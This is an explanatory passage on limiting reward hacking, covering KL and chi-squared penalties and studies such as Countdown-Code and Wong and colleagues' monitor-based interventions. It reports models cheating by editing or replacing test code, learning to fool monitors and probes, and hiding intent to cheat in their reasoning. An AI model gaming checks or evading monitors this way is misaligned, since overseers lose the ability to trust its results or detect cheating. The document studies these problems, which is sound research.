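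Choosing at random from the top-scoring options gives a lower average score than taking the best one. If scores follow a standard bell curve, a random choice from the top 1% averages 2.7, while the best of a million averages 4.9. Choosing from the top 0.01% raises the average to 4.0 but allows the expected harm to grow 10,000-fold.

### Staying close to a reference model

A softer limit is the penalty that chatbot developers commonly subtract for moving away from the original, or *reference*, model. As Wang and colleagues write it, training maximises

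average reward − β × D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence introduced earlier and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, each answer's original probability is multiplied by a number proportional to e^(reward/β). If one answer scores a point more than another, its relative probability rises by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1 and 22,000 when β is 0.1.

A 1% quantiliser has a KL divergence (D) of ln 100, or about 4.6, from its base distribution. But the quantiliser limits how much more likely each action can become, while a KL penalty limits only an average. An answer that is still rare after training adds little to that average, even if training has made it millions of times more likely.

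Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail when the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, because some policies then have an average score as high as you like and a D as close to zero as you like. The table shows the effect of making very high scores more common in two cases. The chance of a score above x is 1/x³ in the first case and e^(−x), which is not heavy-tailed, in the second.

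| Scores made more common | New frequency | Rise in average score | D, power law | D, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 or more | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 or more | 0.0003 | 10 |

The penalty for the same gain stays at about 10 with the exponential distribution but shrinks towards zero with the power law. If the extreme scores are errors, performance on the goal hardly improves, because the model gives its usual answers almost all the time.

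Kwa and colleagues show that such policies exist, but training may not produce them. The exploit also wouldn't be worthwhile with the text they found in their search for high scores, described earlier. If a chatbot produced the highest-scoring of that text 1% of the time, D would be about 13 and the average score would rise by only about 0.02. If errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, and there is no upper limit on how well the goal can be met, weakening the penalty can improve how well it is met without limit.

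Limiting the reward also removes the loophole, but it can mean that a trading program receives the same penalty for a catastrophic loss as for a very large one.

### A stricter penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues propose two changes to the KL penalty. The first is to replace D with the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average of

(new probability ÷ old probability) − 1.

D uses the logarithm of this ratio, so it grows slowly as an answer becomes more unusual. In the first row of the table above, training makes the extreme scores 10 million times as common under the power law, which gives a D of 0.15 but a χ² of about 100,000. In the second row, D falls but χ² rises to about 100 million.

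The second change is to compare the situations the system reaches as well as its actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step took actions similar to the original policy's but led to blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and the goal have a correlation of r in the situations and actions that occur under an existing *base policy*. They prove that

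gain in goal ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where both gains are relative to the base policy and measured in its standard deviations. If r is 0.8, the proxy gains 1 and χ² is 1, the goal gains at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the goal might get worse.

The table shows how well policies did on the goal in four simulated tasks. Higher is better, and the first two rows are in thousands. For a chatbot, each answer counts as a single action, so comparing actions gives the same penalty as comparing situations.

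| Task | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Insulin doses | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic measures | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, the automated cars blocked the slip roads. This kept motorway traffic moving freely but left other drivers stuck. The stricter penalty made the largest difference for insulin doses, where the ordinary one achieved nothing. For the chatbot, the difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between runs.

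These figures show each method at its best strength, which a designer could not identify without measuring the goal. The stricter penalty seemed to work over a wider range of strengths, but it requires a second neural network to estimate how much the situations have changed. The pandemic task shows a drawback of staying close to a base policy. The policy trained on the goal did far better than any of the others, but a penalty of this kind discourages a system from moving that far.

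### Changing how language models are trained

Researchers have also tested ways to make reward hacking less likely during training. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and a file that checks the answer. A model could solve the puzzle, or cheat by editing the file or the puzzle. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 example solutions, and around 1.2% of those that passed the check were cheats. After training on these examples and then with reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated 96% of the time.

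Each remedy in the table reduced cheating to below 20%, but the effects on honest success were very different.

| Remedy | Honest success |
|---|---|
| Strict instructions not to alter the check | Fell to zero |
| Milder instructions | Levelled off near 40% |
| Telling the model to cheat during training, then removing the instruction | Fell, then partly recovered |
| Penalty for cheating | Recovered and kept improving |
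| Removing the cheats from the examples | Reached about 78% |

The first remedy would look successful if we measured only the rate of cheating, but the model had stopped solving puzzles. The penalty also cut cheating on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. But cheating was unusually easy to detect in the puzzles, because every cheat altered a file and a simple comparison could reveal the change. Removing bad examples requires a reliable way to check them, though developers have to check them only once.

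In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested remedies that rely on imperfect detection. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems in which it could replace the function that tested its code. They ran each experiment ten times, each time with the data in a different order. Without a remedy, every run ended in reward hacking.

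Using easier problems reduced that to 60% of runs. The model could initially solve 49% of the easier problems and 20% of the standard ones. Doubling the training length made little difference, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the cheating.

The rewards may be one reason difficulty matters when a monitor is present. A correct program earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for code that ran. Suppose a monitor judges 90% of answers correctly and takes 3 points from any answer it flags. Cheating then earns 0.8 on average, while honest attempts earn 1.25 if 35% of them succeed. If only 20% succeed, honest attempts earn 0.8, the same as cheating.

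Wong and colleagues combined easier examples with a more capable judge and a lower threshold for flagging answers. For a medical chatbot, this cut the rate of agreeing with patients' wrong suggestions by 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, without reducing performance. For a program that wrote biographies, it cut the rate of reward hacking (inventing facts) by 86 points. A *probe*, which detects signs of cheating in the model's internal activity, cut the rate for biographies by only 9 points, even with similar improvements.

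### When a remedy only hides the behaviour

A model can avoid a penalty for detected cheating by evading detection as well as by being honest. In Wong and colleagues' programming experiments, most runs with a basic monitor still ended in reward hacking. The models learned to write answers that the monitor misjudged, so its accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work.

Simulated monitors that made mistakes at random did at least as well as real ones, even when the simulated monitors were less accurate. A real monitor tends to repeat the same mistakes, which gives a model a pattern to exploit that random mistakes don't. Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but also encouraged more evasion. At one of the strongest penalty settings, the model collapsed into giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

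Some models' internal activity also changed in ways that made a probe less effective. This happened even in some runs where cheating stayed rare, so a low rate of cheating doesn't show that the probe still works. Discarding flagged answers instead of penalising them prevented this change, but models could still cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start.

Khalifa and colleagues describe a similar result from 2025. Baker and colleagues trained a model under increasing pressure, and it stopped revealing in its written reasoning that it intended to cheat, but kept cheating at a high rate.

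A second monitor may not solve the problem. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three other judges that had played no part in training. The researchers could still count the cases of cheating because they had built the loophole and could check for it directly. A developer who doesn't know where the loopholes are can't do this, and may think cheating has fallen when the monitors are just detecting less of it.
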